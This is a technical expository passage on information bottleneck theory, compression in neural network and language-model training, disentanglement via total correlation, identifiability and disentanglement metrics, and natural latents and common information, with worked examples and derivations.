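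In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) went on to measure mutual information in networks during training. They trained small networks, with up to seven hidden layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, to give a yes-or-no label to each of 4,096 patterns of 12 bits. To estimate the mutual information, they sorted each neuron's activation, which the tanh function kept between −1 and 1, into one of 30 equal bins.

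Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the layers gained information about the label in a short first phase of training, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. They attributed this loss of information to stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a random sample of the data. Once the training error is small, random variation in the updates outweighs their average direction and the weights drift. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that the resulting compression was largely why deep networks do not overfit.

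In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested three of the theory's claims: that training has a fitting phase and then a compression phase, that compression causes good generalization, and that the randomness of gradient descent causes compression. They concluded that none of the three holds in general. Whether a compression phase appears depends largely on the neurons' activation function. It appears with tanh but not with ReLU, the now common function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Networks without a compression phase could still generalize.

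Tanh can produce the effect in a single neuron. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, all equally likely. With a weight of 0.5, the outputs are about 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91, which fall into three different bins, so the bin identifies the input. Training usually makes weights larger. With a weight of 2, the outputs are about 0.964, 0.9993 and 0.99999. These all fall into the top bin, so the measured information drops from 1.58 bits to zero, although the outputs still differ. A ReLU neuron with a weight of 2 outputs 2, 4 and 6, which remain well separated.

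In an updated version of the paper, Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the compression phase with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise because it uses all the data for every update. Consistent with one part of the bottleneck account, when only part of the input mattered for the task, hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part. They did this while fitting the labels, not in a later phase, and total information about the input could rise throughout.

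Goldfeld and colleagues describe a more basic problem with the measurements in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). If a deterministic network maps 4,096 equally likely inputs to 4,096 different activation patterns, I(X; T) is 12 bits, and it stays at 12 bits as long as no two patterns become identical. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X; T) is typically infinite, because a real number of unlimited precision can hold unlimited information. When the measured value falls during training, it is therefore because activations have moved close enough together to share a bin, not because the true mutual information has fallen. With finer bins, the measured fall may vanish.

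Clustering of this kind can still be worth measuring. Adding noise to the activations, like binning them, makes I(X; T) finite and sensitive to how close together the activations are. But the number of bits then depends on the noise level or bin width the experimenter chooses, as well as on the network.

In more recent theory, a network has to limit how much its encoder depends on the training data, as well as how much T retains about the input. An encoder can memorize the label of every training image and output it as T. T then holds very few bits about the image, all of them about the label, so it looks ideally compressed on the training data, but the encoder does no better than chance on new images. The classical objective doesn't penalize this because it treats the encoder as fixed before the data are drawn. Yang and colleagues credit the first rigorous generalization guarantee based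 on the bottleneck to Kawaguchi and colleagues, who added a term for how much the learned encoder depends on its training set.

Yang and colleagues then connect that term to description length. For weights of finite precision,

information in the encoder about the training set ≤ H(weights) ≤ average length of a code for the weights.

A network whose weights have a short description can't have stored much about its particular training set. The memorizing encoder produces a short T, but its weights need a long description. So as of 2026 the link between compression and generalization is defensible, but only if the description length of the encoder's weights is counted along with the two terms of the original objective. Whether ordinary training passes through a compression phase is a separate empirical question, which researchers have recently revisited with much larger networks.

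### Language-model training as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured the information plane for language models. They defined X as the text up to a given token, Y as the text after it, and T as the model's activations at that token. Most long contexts occur only once, so they labelled X and Y using only the nearest one to four tokens.

Their estimator is a soft form of binning. It scales every activation vector to length 1, compares it with 100 random directions, and divides it among them according to how closely it points towards each. The entropy of this division, averaged across all tokens before the entropy is taken, estimates the layer's entropy. Repeating the calculation for tokens that share a label and subtracting the result from the layer's entropy gives the mutual information. The method needs little enough compute to run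 on a model with 32 billion parameters, but it ignores the lengths of the vectors and measures clustering at only one resolution. Conklin and colleagues claim only that their estimates allow comparisons on the same data, not that they recover the true entropy.

They applied it to checkpoints of OLMo2, an open family of language models, using 10,000 samples of web text. The 7-billion-parameter model first gained information about the following text, then slowly lost information about the preceding text, starting roughly when its prediction loss began to level off. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted away from the supposed optimum.

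The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters compressed, while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding late in training, so size alone does not explain which models compress. The Pythia models had seen only about 7.5% as much text as the 1-billion OLMo2 model, and Conklin and colleagues suggest that the size needed depends on how much data the model has to compress.

The paper also compared 47 finished models on six benchmarks. Information about the current token correlated negatively with average performance (−0.38), and information about the next token hardly correlated at all (0.08). The ratio of next-token to current-token information, which the paper calls optimality, had a correlation of 0.52. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.76, was the information that activations hold about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. Optimality did not predict how well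 models follow precise instructions (0.07).

"Optimality" is too strong a name for this ratio, because a value below 1 may reflect unavoidable noise rather than wasted capacity. A ratio of 1 means that every bit kept about X yields a full bit about Y. No encoder can achieve that with noisy data. In the example where the third token sometimes comes from the wrong topic, the ratio can't exceed 0.64. Text is noisy in this way, since a context seldom determines what follows. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their line is generally looser than the true frontier, which they could not compute at this scale.

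The line is also not a strict limit when the labels are truncated, because the activations depend on the whole context and so can hold more information about the next token than about the current one.

The reported approach to the line with longer labels may also have a mundane explanation. If every four-token label occurred only once, each label, whether for the preceding or following text, would pick out a single activation vector. The two estimates would then be equal, and the ratio would be 1 for any model, trained or untrained. Real samples fall short of this extreme, but longer labels bring them closer to it. The one-token results are less vulnerable to this problem, and they do show a fall in measured information about the input in several large models. Correlations across finished models can't show whether that fall causes better performance.

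### Human categories and model categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used a related trade-off to compare language models with people. They digitized three classic psychology studies in which people had judged how well items fit categories, such as whether a robin or a bat is a good example of a bird. Together the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took the vectors for these items from more than 40 models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, and grouped them with k-means, a standard algorithm that forms clusters around central points.

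The clusters matched human categories much better than chance would. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models averaged about 0.45 with the vectors from their input layer and about 0.55 with those from their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and equalled or beat models a hundred times its size. The models did much worse on typicality. The similarity between an item's vector and its category's vector correlated only weakly with human typicality ratings, at 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models trained to generate text.

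Shani and colleagues then scored each set of categories C by

I(X; C) + β × average squared distance of items from the centre of their category,

with β = 1. The clusters from the models scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters they tried. The paper concludes that language models compress aggressively while humans keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance.

The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. This objective has no Y to predict. It instead measures squared distance between the models' own vectors, which is exactly what k-means reduces. If people class penguins with birds but a model's vector for "penguin" lies nearer to the fish, the objective penalizes the human grouping, while k-means moves "penguin" to the fish cluster. Human categories could therefore score worse than k-means clusters and still be efficient for human purposes.

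Efficient compression can also produce graded categories, in which some members are more typical than others. Martínez worked out the best code for an invented world whose objects form four clusters. With 2 bits, the code assigns every object to one of four signals and decodes each signal as the centre of its cluster. Some objects lie closer to the centre than others, which is enough to account for typicality.

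Shani and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the score and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20). This is compatible with the positive correlation that Conklin and colleagues found, because they measured activations on running text, while Shani and colleagues scored clusters of isolated nouns. Both studies call their quantity compression, but a result about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

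### How much to keep, not how to divide it

The bottleneck adds something that total description length lacks, a criterion for which information matters. In the three-token data it finds the topic and drops the identity bit without anyone naming either. But T is a single variable in the objective, even if it consists of many neurons. Mutual information does not change when one relabels a variable one-to-one:

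I(X; T) = I(X; ψ(T)) and I(T; Y) = I(ψ(T); Y)

for any function ψ that can be undone. Every such relabelling of T gets the same score.

The exact bottleneck objective can have the same value for modular and non-modular representations. For example, let X be all three tokens and Y the first two. The best T at any β above 1 keeps three bits: the topic and the identity bits of the first two tokens. T could store these as three separate bits, or replace the first identity bit with a bit for whether the first two tokens are the same word. It could also be a serial number from 1 to 8, with no separate parts. Each version has I(X; T) = 3 and I(T; Y) = 3, so the objective is 3 − 3β for all of them. Minimum description length adds a few bits for a more complicated decoding rule, but the exact bottleneck takes no account of how hard T is to decode.

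Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby regarded this invariance as an advantage, since it let them compare layers whose individual neurons encode entirely different features. They called interpreting a single neuron "practically meaningless", because very many different networks perform almost equally well. Conklin and colleagues likewise present their method as a way to interpret a model as a whole. The invariance is not a problem for those purposes, but it means that a layer's position on the information plane is no evidence about whether the layer has separable parts. A layer with one neuron per concept can occupy the same point as a layer with the same information scrambled across all its neurons.

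Training with the variational version can favour some arrangements, for example when r(t) treats the coordinates of T as independent. That preference comes from the choice of r and the encoder's noise. Making a division into parts the goal requires an added penalty that changes when information moves between coordinates. The most direct candidate is a penalty on total correlation.

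## Independent parts: total correlation and disentanglement

Penalizing the total correlation of the latents should discourage duplicated information, such as a topic stored once for every token. The idea that the parts of a representation should be statistically independent came from research on the senses, before deep learning.

### Redundancy in the senses

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing comparatively little information. By redundancy he meant unused capacity, much as Shannon had. If a code is fully reversible, the latents z have the same joint entropy as the data, whatever the code. In

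TC(z) = Σ H(zⱼ) − H(z),

only the sum can then change, so the code with the smallest sum of separate entropies also has the lowest total correlation. Barlow et al. (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, explored ways to find such codes.

At zero total correlation the code is factorial, meaning the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, tried to achieve this by training each unit to be as unpredictable as possible from the others. Independence may also help later learning. Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, argued that it lets a learner form associations with combinations of elements as well as with single ones. If two independent elements are each active 10% of the time, they should be active together 1% of the time, so a higher rate would suggest that they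 are associated.

Barlow later gave up the emphasis on compression. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he noted that the two human optic nerves have just over two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex probably has about a billion neurons, so redundancy seems to increase between them. Compact codes also make it hard to learn how often an input occurs, because each element is active for many different inputs. In a simple model, counting R inputs reliably took about R elements, although log₂ R are enough to tell the inputs apart. For 1,024 inputs, that means about 1,024 elements for counting, but only 10 for telling them apart. Barlow concluded that a code should make hidden redundancy explicit instead of removing it. Another reason to keep some redundancy is that nothing else can reduce the effects of noise in the units, as Doi and Lewicki pointed out in *Sparse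 Coding of Natural Images Using an Overcomplete Set* (2004).

### Splitting the autoencoder's penalty

Machine learning took up independence mainly through the variational autoencoder (VAE), which is the variational information bottleneck with the input itself as the thing to predict. The encoder q(z | x) turns an input x into latents z, and a decoder network rebuilds x from z. The fixed distribution p(z) is usually a set of independent standard Gaussians. The quantity to minimize is

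average of −log₂ p(x | z) + β × average of D[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)].

Here β multiplies the penalty, and an ordinary VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE uses a larger value, and on simple images its latents often matched recognizable factors such as position or size.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, explained this by splitting the penalty. Let q(z) be the distribution of the latents over the whole dataset. If p(z) treats the latents as independent, then

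q(z | x) / p(z) = [q(z | x) / q(z)] × [q(z) / Π q(zⱼ)] × [Π q(zⱼ) / Π p(zⱼ)].

Averaging the logarithms gives

average of D[q(z | x) ‖ p(z)] = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ D[q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)].

I(x; z) is the index-code mutual information, so called because Chen and colleagues identify each training example by an index number. It measures how much information the latents contain about which example the encoder received. The last sum is the dimension-wise term, which measures how much each latent's own distribution differs from the one chosen for it.

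To see why the split matters, suppose the inputs are single tokens from the four-word vocabulary, a noiseless encoder produces two binary latents, and p(z) treats the latents as independent fair coin flips.

| What the two latents store | I(x; z) | TC(z) | Dimension-wise | Penalty at β = 1 | All terms × 6 | Only TC × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The topic, twice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| The topic and the identity bit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 |

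The ordinary penalty is 2 bits for either code, although one of them holds twice as much information. Raising β multiplies both penalties equally, and so penalizes all information more heavily. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed the β-TCVAE, which raises the weight on total correlation alone. FactorVAE, by Kim and Mnih, has an equivalent objective but estimates total correlation with an additional network.

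On computer-generated shapes and faces, the β-TCVAE achieved a better trade-off than the β-VAE between disentanglement and fit to the data, as measured by the ordinary VAE objective. Disentanglement here means the degree to which separate latents represent separate factors. Averaged over 40 random starts, settings with lower total correlation also had much better disentanglement. But single runs varied a lot, and some did poorly even at the best settings.

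### Why independence does not determine the parts

Suppose a program draws an object's size z₁ and its hue z₂, suitably scaled, from two independent standard Gaussians and then renders an image. Rotating these coordinates by 45 degrees gives

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance 1. They are jointly Gaussian with covariance (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent and, like size and hue, have zero total correlation. But raising the size by 1 raises both u and v by about 0.71, and each carries half a bit of information about size and half a bit about hue. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images.

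Rotating two independent Gaussian factors of equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the data can't determine the original factors. If independent factors are non-Gaussian and mix linearly, the data do determine them, up to order and scale, by a classical result of independent component analysis. This guarantee doesn't extend to the nonlinear mixing that neural networks allow.

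Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version. Let z have at least two coordinates and a density that factorizes, p(z) = Π p(zᵢ). Then infinitely many one-to-one functions f leave the distribution of z unchanged while, almost everywhere,

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j.

Every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. One can build such a function by stretching each coordinate until its distribution is standard Gaussian, rotating so that all coordinates mix, and then undoing the stretching. A model with latents z and a model with latents f(z) generate the same data. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish the two models, so its output is entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of latents.

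The theorem covers independent factors with a continuous density, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. Discreteness alone doesn't help, since replacing an identity bit with the match bit also leaves the three-token latents independent. The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary generative models. Real data may have additional structure, but a method can use it only by building assumptions about the data into the model.

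Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out whether existing methods already made suitable assumptions. They combined six VAE-based methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets, and scored the models with six measures that compare latents with the true factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

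They also looked for a way to choose settings without labels. They picked the setting that scored best on one measure and dataset, then compared it with a randomly chosen model. The chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials on the same measure and dataset, in 59.3% on a different dataset, and in 54.9% when both the measure and the dataset changed. Scores that need no labels, including reconstruction error and estimated total correlation, did not reliably identify good models.

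Even the independence that the penalties produced was partly an artefact. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of latents sampled from the encoder's distribution, but for most methods they raised the total correlation of that distribution's means, which researchers normally use as the representation.

### What makes factors identifiable

A set of factors is identifiable if every model that fits the data has the same factors, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Identifiability requires either more informative data or tighter restrictions on the model.

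Interventions supply more informative data. If someone changes only the object's size and records the image before and after, one coordinate changes in the size-and-hue representation, but both u and v change in the rotated one. Such image pairs are evidence against the rotated representation, provided the learner knows that only one factor changed.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, use several datasets, or environments, without requiring interventions. They define a one-dimensional concept as a direction a in the latent space, with a value b for how strongly an input shows it. An image has the concept at value b if a · z = b. From a base dataset one can then filter others, for example by keeping only images of dark red objects. With some noise in the filter, the new distribution is

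p_C(z) ∝ p(z) × q(b − a · z),

where q is the density of the noise. The ratio of the two distributions depends on z only through a · z, so a comparison of the datasets carries information about the direction. Under mild assumptions, n + 2 environments are enough to identify n such concepts, up to order, scale and shift. Most earlier guarantees needed about as many environments as the whole latent space has dimensions.

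Rajendran and colleagues achieve this reduction by recovering only the concepts that distinguish the datasets and leaving the rest of the latent space undetermined. If someone makes the datasets by filtering, they have already chosen the concepts. When Rajendran and colleagues apply the theory to language models, they likewise assume that the model represents truthfulness linearly, then use the theory to explain and extend a technique for making answers more truthful.

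Sparsity restricts the factors themselves. Suppose size and hue are replaced by two independent factors that are each zero 90% of the time. The average number of non-zero coordinates is then 0.2. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates are typically non-zero whenever either factor is, so the average rises to 0.38, and a penalty on the number of non-zero latents favours the original factors. Sparse autoencoders depend on this kind of preference. The calculation rules out only rotations, and ruling out arbitrary nonlinear mixtures takes further assumptions. One candidate is the interaction asymmetry of Brady and colleagues, which restricts how different concepts may combine.

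In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) restrict each latent to a small set of values and strongly penalize large weights. The decoder then has to build many outputs from few values, which is easiest if each value always means the same thing. Both the restriction and the penalty were necessary in their tests. They conjecture that the simplest map from the grid of possible latent values to the data is close to the true one. This assumes that short descriptions tend to be correct, and they do not prove identifiability.

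Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, argue that modern generative models separate at least some concepts despite the impossibility results. In their main experiments, an image generator trained on large red, large blue and small red circles learned to produce small blue ones. This is good evidence that a network can recombine concepts, but it is not a counterexample to the theorem, because the generator received the colour and size of each training image as input, so the factors were labelled.

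### Scores for known factors

When researchers generate the images themselves, they know the true factors and can check a representation against them. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, distinguish three properties:

- Modularity: each latent carries information about only one factor.
- Compactness: each factor sits in only one latent.
- Explicitness: the latents together allow one to recover each factor completely, ideally by a simple rule.

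Compactness is the least clearly desirable. An angle stored as one number jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 during a smooth turn. Storing its sine and cosine instead avoids the jump but takes two latents. Compactness also conflicts with modularity when there are more active latents than factors, because if each latent carries information about exactly one factor, at least two must encode the same factor. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) prioritizes modularity.

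Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG), which is the difference between the largest and second-largest amounts of information that single latents carry about a factor, divided by the factor's entropy and averaged over factors. Suppose size and colour are independent and each take four equally likely values. Latent z₁ records whether the size is among the two larger or the two smaller, z₂ records which of those two it is, and z₃ records the colour. Since z₁ and z₂ each carry one bit about size, the gap for size is 0. The gap for colour is 1, so the MIG is 0.5.

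| Bits about | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Gap ÷ entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (2 bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1) / 2 = 0 |
| Colour (2 bits) | 0 | 0 | 2 | (2 − 0) / 2 = 1 |

MIG is 0.5, although no latent mixes the two factors. If one latent instead encodes a serial number for each of the 16 combinations and another is constant, the first carries 2 bits about size and 2 about colour, the second carries none, and MIG is 1, its maximum. MIG penalizes rotated factors because a rotation spreads each factor over several latents. But it measures compactness, so it can't detect that a single latent encodes both factors.

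Hsu and colleagues therefore proposed InfoMEC, a set of separate scores for modularity (InfoM), explicitness (InfoE) and compactness (InfoC). To compute InfoM, they divide the mutual information between each latent and each factor by the factor's entropy. They then take each latent's largest value as a share of its total over all factors, average these shares over the active latents, and rescale the average so that an even spread scores 0. They compute InfoC the same way, but for each factor across latents. The divided size code has an InfoM of 1 and an InfoC of 0.63, and the serial number has an InfoM of 0. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes, their quantized autoencoder reached an InfoM of 0.99, but its InfoC of 0.53 was below the β-TCVAE's 0.62.

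DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, uses trained predictors in place of mutual information. A predictor estimates each factor from all the latents, and one records how much each latent contributes. If a latent's contributions to the K factors, scaled to sum to 1, are P₁, …, P_K, its disentanglement is

1 + Σ Pₖ log_K Pₖ.

A latent's disentanglement score is 1 if the latent helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor, and informativeness measures the accuracy of the predictions. The scores depend on the predictor. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) warns that with too few samples a predictor can overfit and make a representation look more explicit than it is.

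### Disagreements and correlated factors

Scores with similar aims can differ widely for the same latent. For example, a latent might hold 1 bit about size and half a bit about colour. An earlier modularity score, by Ridgeway and Mozer, squares the unwanted information, divides it by the square of the largest value and, when there are two factors, subtracts the result from 1. This gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The InfoM calculation gives 0.33, and DCI disentanglement gives 0.08 if the predictor's contributions are also in a two-to-one ratio. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) calls both the Ridgeway–Mozer score and DCI disentanglement ad hoc.

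*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) tested the common measures on artificial representations with known defects. Its results for a rotated representation range from nearly perfect to little better than random:

| Representation | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated factors | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

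The BetaVAE score uses pairs of inputs that share the value of one factor and measures how well a linear classifier can identify that factor from the differences between their latents. The classifier can use all the latents together, so a high score doesn't require each factor to correspond to a single latent. The FactorVAE score instead uses only the latent that varies least when one factor is fixed.

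These differences also matter for trained models. Locatello and colleagues found that all their measures except Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity agreed strongly on a simple dataset of shapes and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, calls the differences systematic. Carbonneau and colleagues add that even correlated measures can select different models.

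Correlated factors cause a deeper problem. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of apples and bananas. 80% of the apples are red and the rest yellow, while 80% of the bananas are yellow and the rest red. Type and colour then share 0.28 bits of information. A representation with one latent for type and one for colour separates the factors perfectly, but its MIG is only 0.72 and its InfoM only 0.56, because each latent also carries information about the other factor.

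A penalty on total correlation makes things worse here because it favours a different pair of latents, the type and a bit for whether the colour is the usual one. These are independent, and their separate entropies add up to 1.72 bits, compared with 2 bits for type and colour. This code stores nothing twice, but it has no latent for colour. By the central claim, this code is therefore better than the factors a person would probably have named. Whether that is an error depends on what the representation is for. "Unusual colour" is a reasonable concept, but someone who wants to know the colour has to read both latents.

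Models can sometimes separate factors that are moderately dependent. Chen and colleagues trained models on faces whose horizontal and vertical angles were unevenly sampled or correlated, with the most likely combination four times as frequent as the least likely. In every condition, some runs still separated the two angles, but success was less likely overall than with uniform, independent sampling.

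### When nobody knows the factors

Every measure in Locatello and colleagues' study needs either many labels for the true factors or access to the process that generated the data. Neither is available for a language model, because nobody has a complete list of the factors behind its training text. Researchers can label a few factors, such as a passage's language or sentiment, and test the activations for them.

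Such a score can mislead when the list leaves out a factor. If a latent holds one bit about sentiment and three bits about grammar, and only sentiment and language are on the list, the latent can get a perfect modularity score. Adding grammar to the list would lower the score without any change to the network. The labelled factors are also likely to be correlated in real text, so a low score doesn't prove that the model has mixed them.

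Measures that need no list of factors are based on how a network's units connect and behave. A theory of good latents also needs no such list if its conditions are defined in terms of the observed variables. One such condition is that the latent can be recovered from each of several different parts of the data.

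## Natural latents: mediation and redundancy

Two readers can predict the same texts equally well and still explain them differently. One reader may posit a topic to account for what the three tokens have in common, while another treats the first token itself as the explanation. Both assign the same probability to every triple, so no amount of further text can show which of them is right. W. V. O. Quine popularized this problem in philosophy. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which latents avoid it.

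Alice and Bob are now two agents who assign the same probabilities to some observed variables. Each uses a latent that accounts for all the dependence between those variables. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, but she wants a guarantee that the value of hers can be calculated from the value of his. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural, meaning that it satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions. They hope to apply the result to translation between people and AI systems, and between scientific theories and their successors.

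### The two conditions

A latent Λ satisfies the mediation condition if the observed variables are independent of one another once Λ is known. The error is the total correlation that remains:

Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) ≤ ε_med.

For two variables the left side is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the mutual information they still have when one knows Λ.

The redundancy condition is recoverability in the strong sense, where every observed variable is enough on its own. Its deterministic form is

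H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for every i.

The stochastic form lets the latent contain noise that no observation reveals. It requires only that each observed variable give nearly everything that all of them together give about the latent:

I(Λ; X₁, …, Xₙ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for every i.

A latent that meets the deterministic form also meets the stochastic one, because once Xᵢ is known, the other variables can't add more information about Λ than the uncertainty that remains. In the exact versions of all three conditions, the errors are zero.

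The table applies these conditions to several candidate latents for the three-token texts. Errors are in bits, and the redundancy columns give the largest error for any token.

| Latent | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy error | Stochastic redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The topic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The topic and an unrelated coin flip | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The first token | 0 | 1 | 1 |
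| The first token's identity bit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All three tokens | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The topic satisfies both mediation and redundancy exactly. Given the topic, each token has 1 bit of entropy and all three together have 3 bits, so no correlation remains, and any one token reveals the topic. The first token also satisfies mediation, since it includes the topic, but it fails redundancy because the other tokens don't reveal its identity bit.

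### Why a mediator determines a redundant latent

The central theorem concerns two different latents. Let M be a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, and let R be a latent that one can recover from either of them. Then M nearly determines R. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of conditional independence, but it also follows from a few lines of information theory. Write

ε_med = I(X₁; X₂ | M), ε₁ = H(R | X₁), ε₂ = H(R | X₂).

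First, split the uncertainty about R that remains after M into a part that X₁ would remove and a part that it would not:

H(R | M) = I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁) ≤ I(R; X₁ | M) + ε₁.

Next, limit the part that X₁ would remove. R and X₂ together reveal at least as much about X₁ as R does alone, so

I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(R, X₂; X₁ | M) = I(X₂; X₁ | M) + I(R; X₁ | M, X₂).

The first term on the right is ε_med. The second is at most ε₂, because X₂ leaves only ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R for X₁ to remove. Therefore

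H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

If neither redundancy error exceeds ε_red, the bound becomes ε_med + 2ε_red, the form Wentworth and Lorell give. When the conditions hold exactly, the bound is zero and R is a function of M. The information in R is present in both X₁ and X₂, and M accounts for everything the two have in common, so M must contain R. With more than two observed variables, the same argument works for any two of them.

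In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with a second batch. The bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Let R be the majority side in the first batch and M the bias. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, mostly from coins that are close to fair. The general bound on H(R | M) is about 0.12 bits, but adding the actual errors gives a bound of 0.058 bits.

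A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant latent, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. Every mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator, and it determines every redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents for the same variables therefore determine each other and differ only in how their values are labeled. None of the earlier criteria gave this kind of uniqueness result for a latent.

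This answers Alice's question in one direction. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so if Alice's is natural, it is a function of his.

The converse is even easier to prove. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. Conditioning on X₁ leaves no uncertainty about it, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and X₁ is a mediator. The same holds for X₂. A latent that is a function of every latent Bob might use must therefore be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem has to assume separately that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise she could use a constant, which is a function of any latent but accounts for none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

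The converse depends on letting Bob choose such degenerate latents. Probably nobody hopes to translate for an agent whose only concept is a raw copy of one observation. If Bob had to use compact latents, some of Alice's latents might be translatable without being natural. Wentworth and Lorell therefore limit their claim that their conditions are the most general to the case with no further constraints.

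### Natural latents and common information

For two observed variables, an exact natural latent in the deterministic form has an entropy equal to their mutual information. Since Λ is a function of X₁, adding it to X₁ changes nothing:

I(X₁; X₂) = I(X₁, Λ; X₂) = I(Λ; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

The last term is zero by mediation, and I(Λ; X₂) = H(Λ) because X₂ determines Λ, so I(X₁; X₂) = H(Λ). In the topic example, the mutual information between two tokens and the entropy of the topic are both 1 bit. For n observed variables, a similar calculation gives a total correlation of (n − 1) H(Λ).

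In most cases no such variable exists. Mutual information is a number of saved bits, and there need not be any variable that consists of exactly those bits. Information theorists studied this problem in the 1970s and arrived at two different measures of common information, whose formulas appear side by side in *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025):

Gács–Körner: the largest H(f(X₁)) such that f(X₁) = g(X₂) with probability 1, for some functions f and g.

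Wyner: the smallest I(W; X₁, X₂) such that X₁ and X₂ are independent given W.

Gács and Körner's measure is the entropy of the largest latent that satisfies exact deterministic redundancy. Wyner's is the information in the smallest exact mediator. The mutual information is at least the first measure and at most the second. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) proves that all three quantities are equal exactly when the Gács–Körner latent also mediates. A natural latent exists under exactly this condition.

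*Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) describes a graph that can be used to look for a natural latent. The values of X₁ are on one side, the values of X₂ are on the other, and a line joins any two that can occur together. For two tokens, lines join "cat" and "dog" on one side to "cat" and "dog" on the other, and the tools form a separate network. The label of the network containing the observed values is the largest redundant latent, here the topic. It is a natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are independent within each network.

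### A case with no natural latent

Now let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so the graph is connected and its label is a constant. The Gács–Körner common information is therefore zero, although X₁ and X₂ have 0.53 bits of mutual information. Wyner's measure is 0.87 bits, by a formula in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019). The best W is a hidden bit, and X₁ and X₂ are noisy copies of it, each wrong about 5% of the time.

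| Observed variables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the three tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two bits that differ one time in ten | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Two Gaussians with correlation 0.9 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.12 |

The noisy bits have no exact natural latent, and the approximate ones are poor. If the latent is X₁, mediation is perfect, but knowing X₂ still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁. If the latent is a constant, there is no redundancy error, but the mediation error is 0.53 bits. When every combination of values can occur, variables have an exact natural latent only if they are independent, and that latent contains no information about them.

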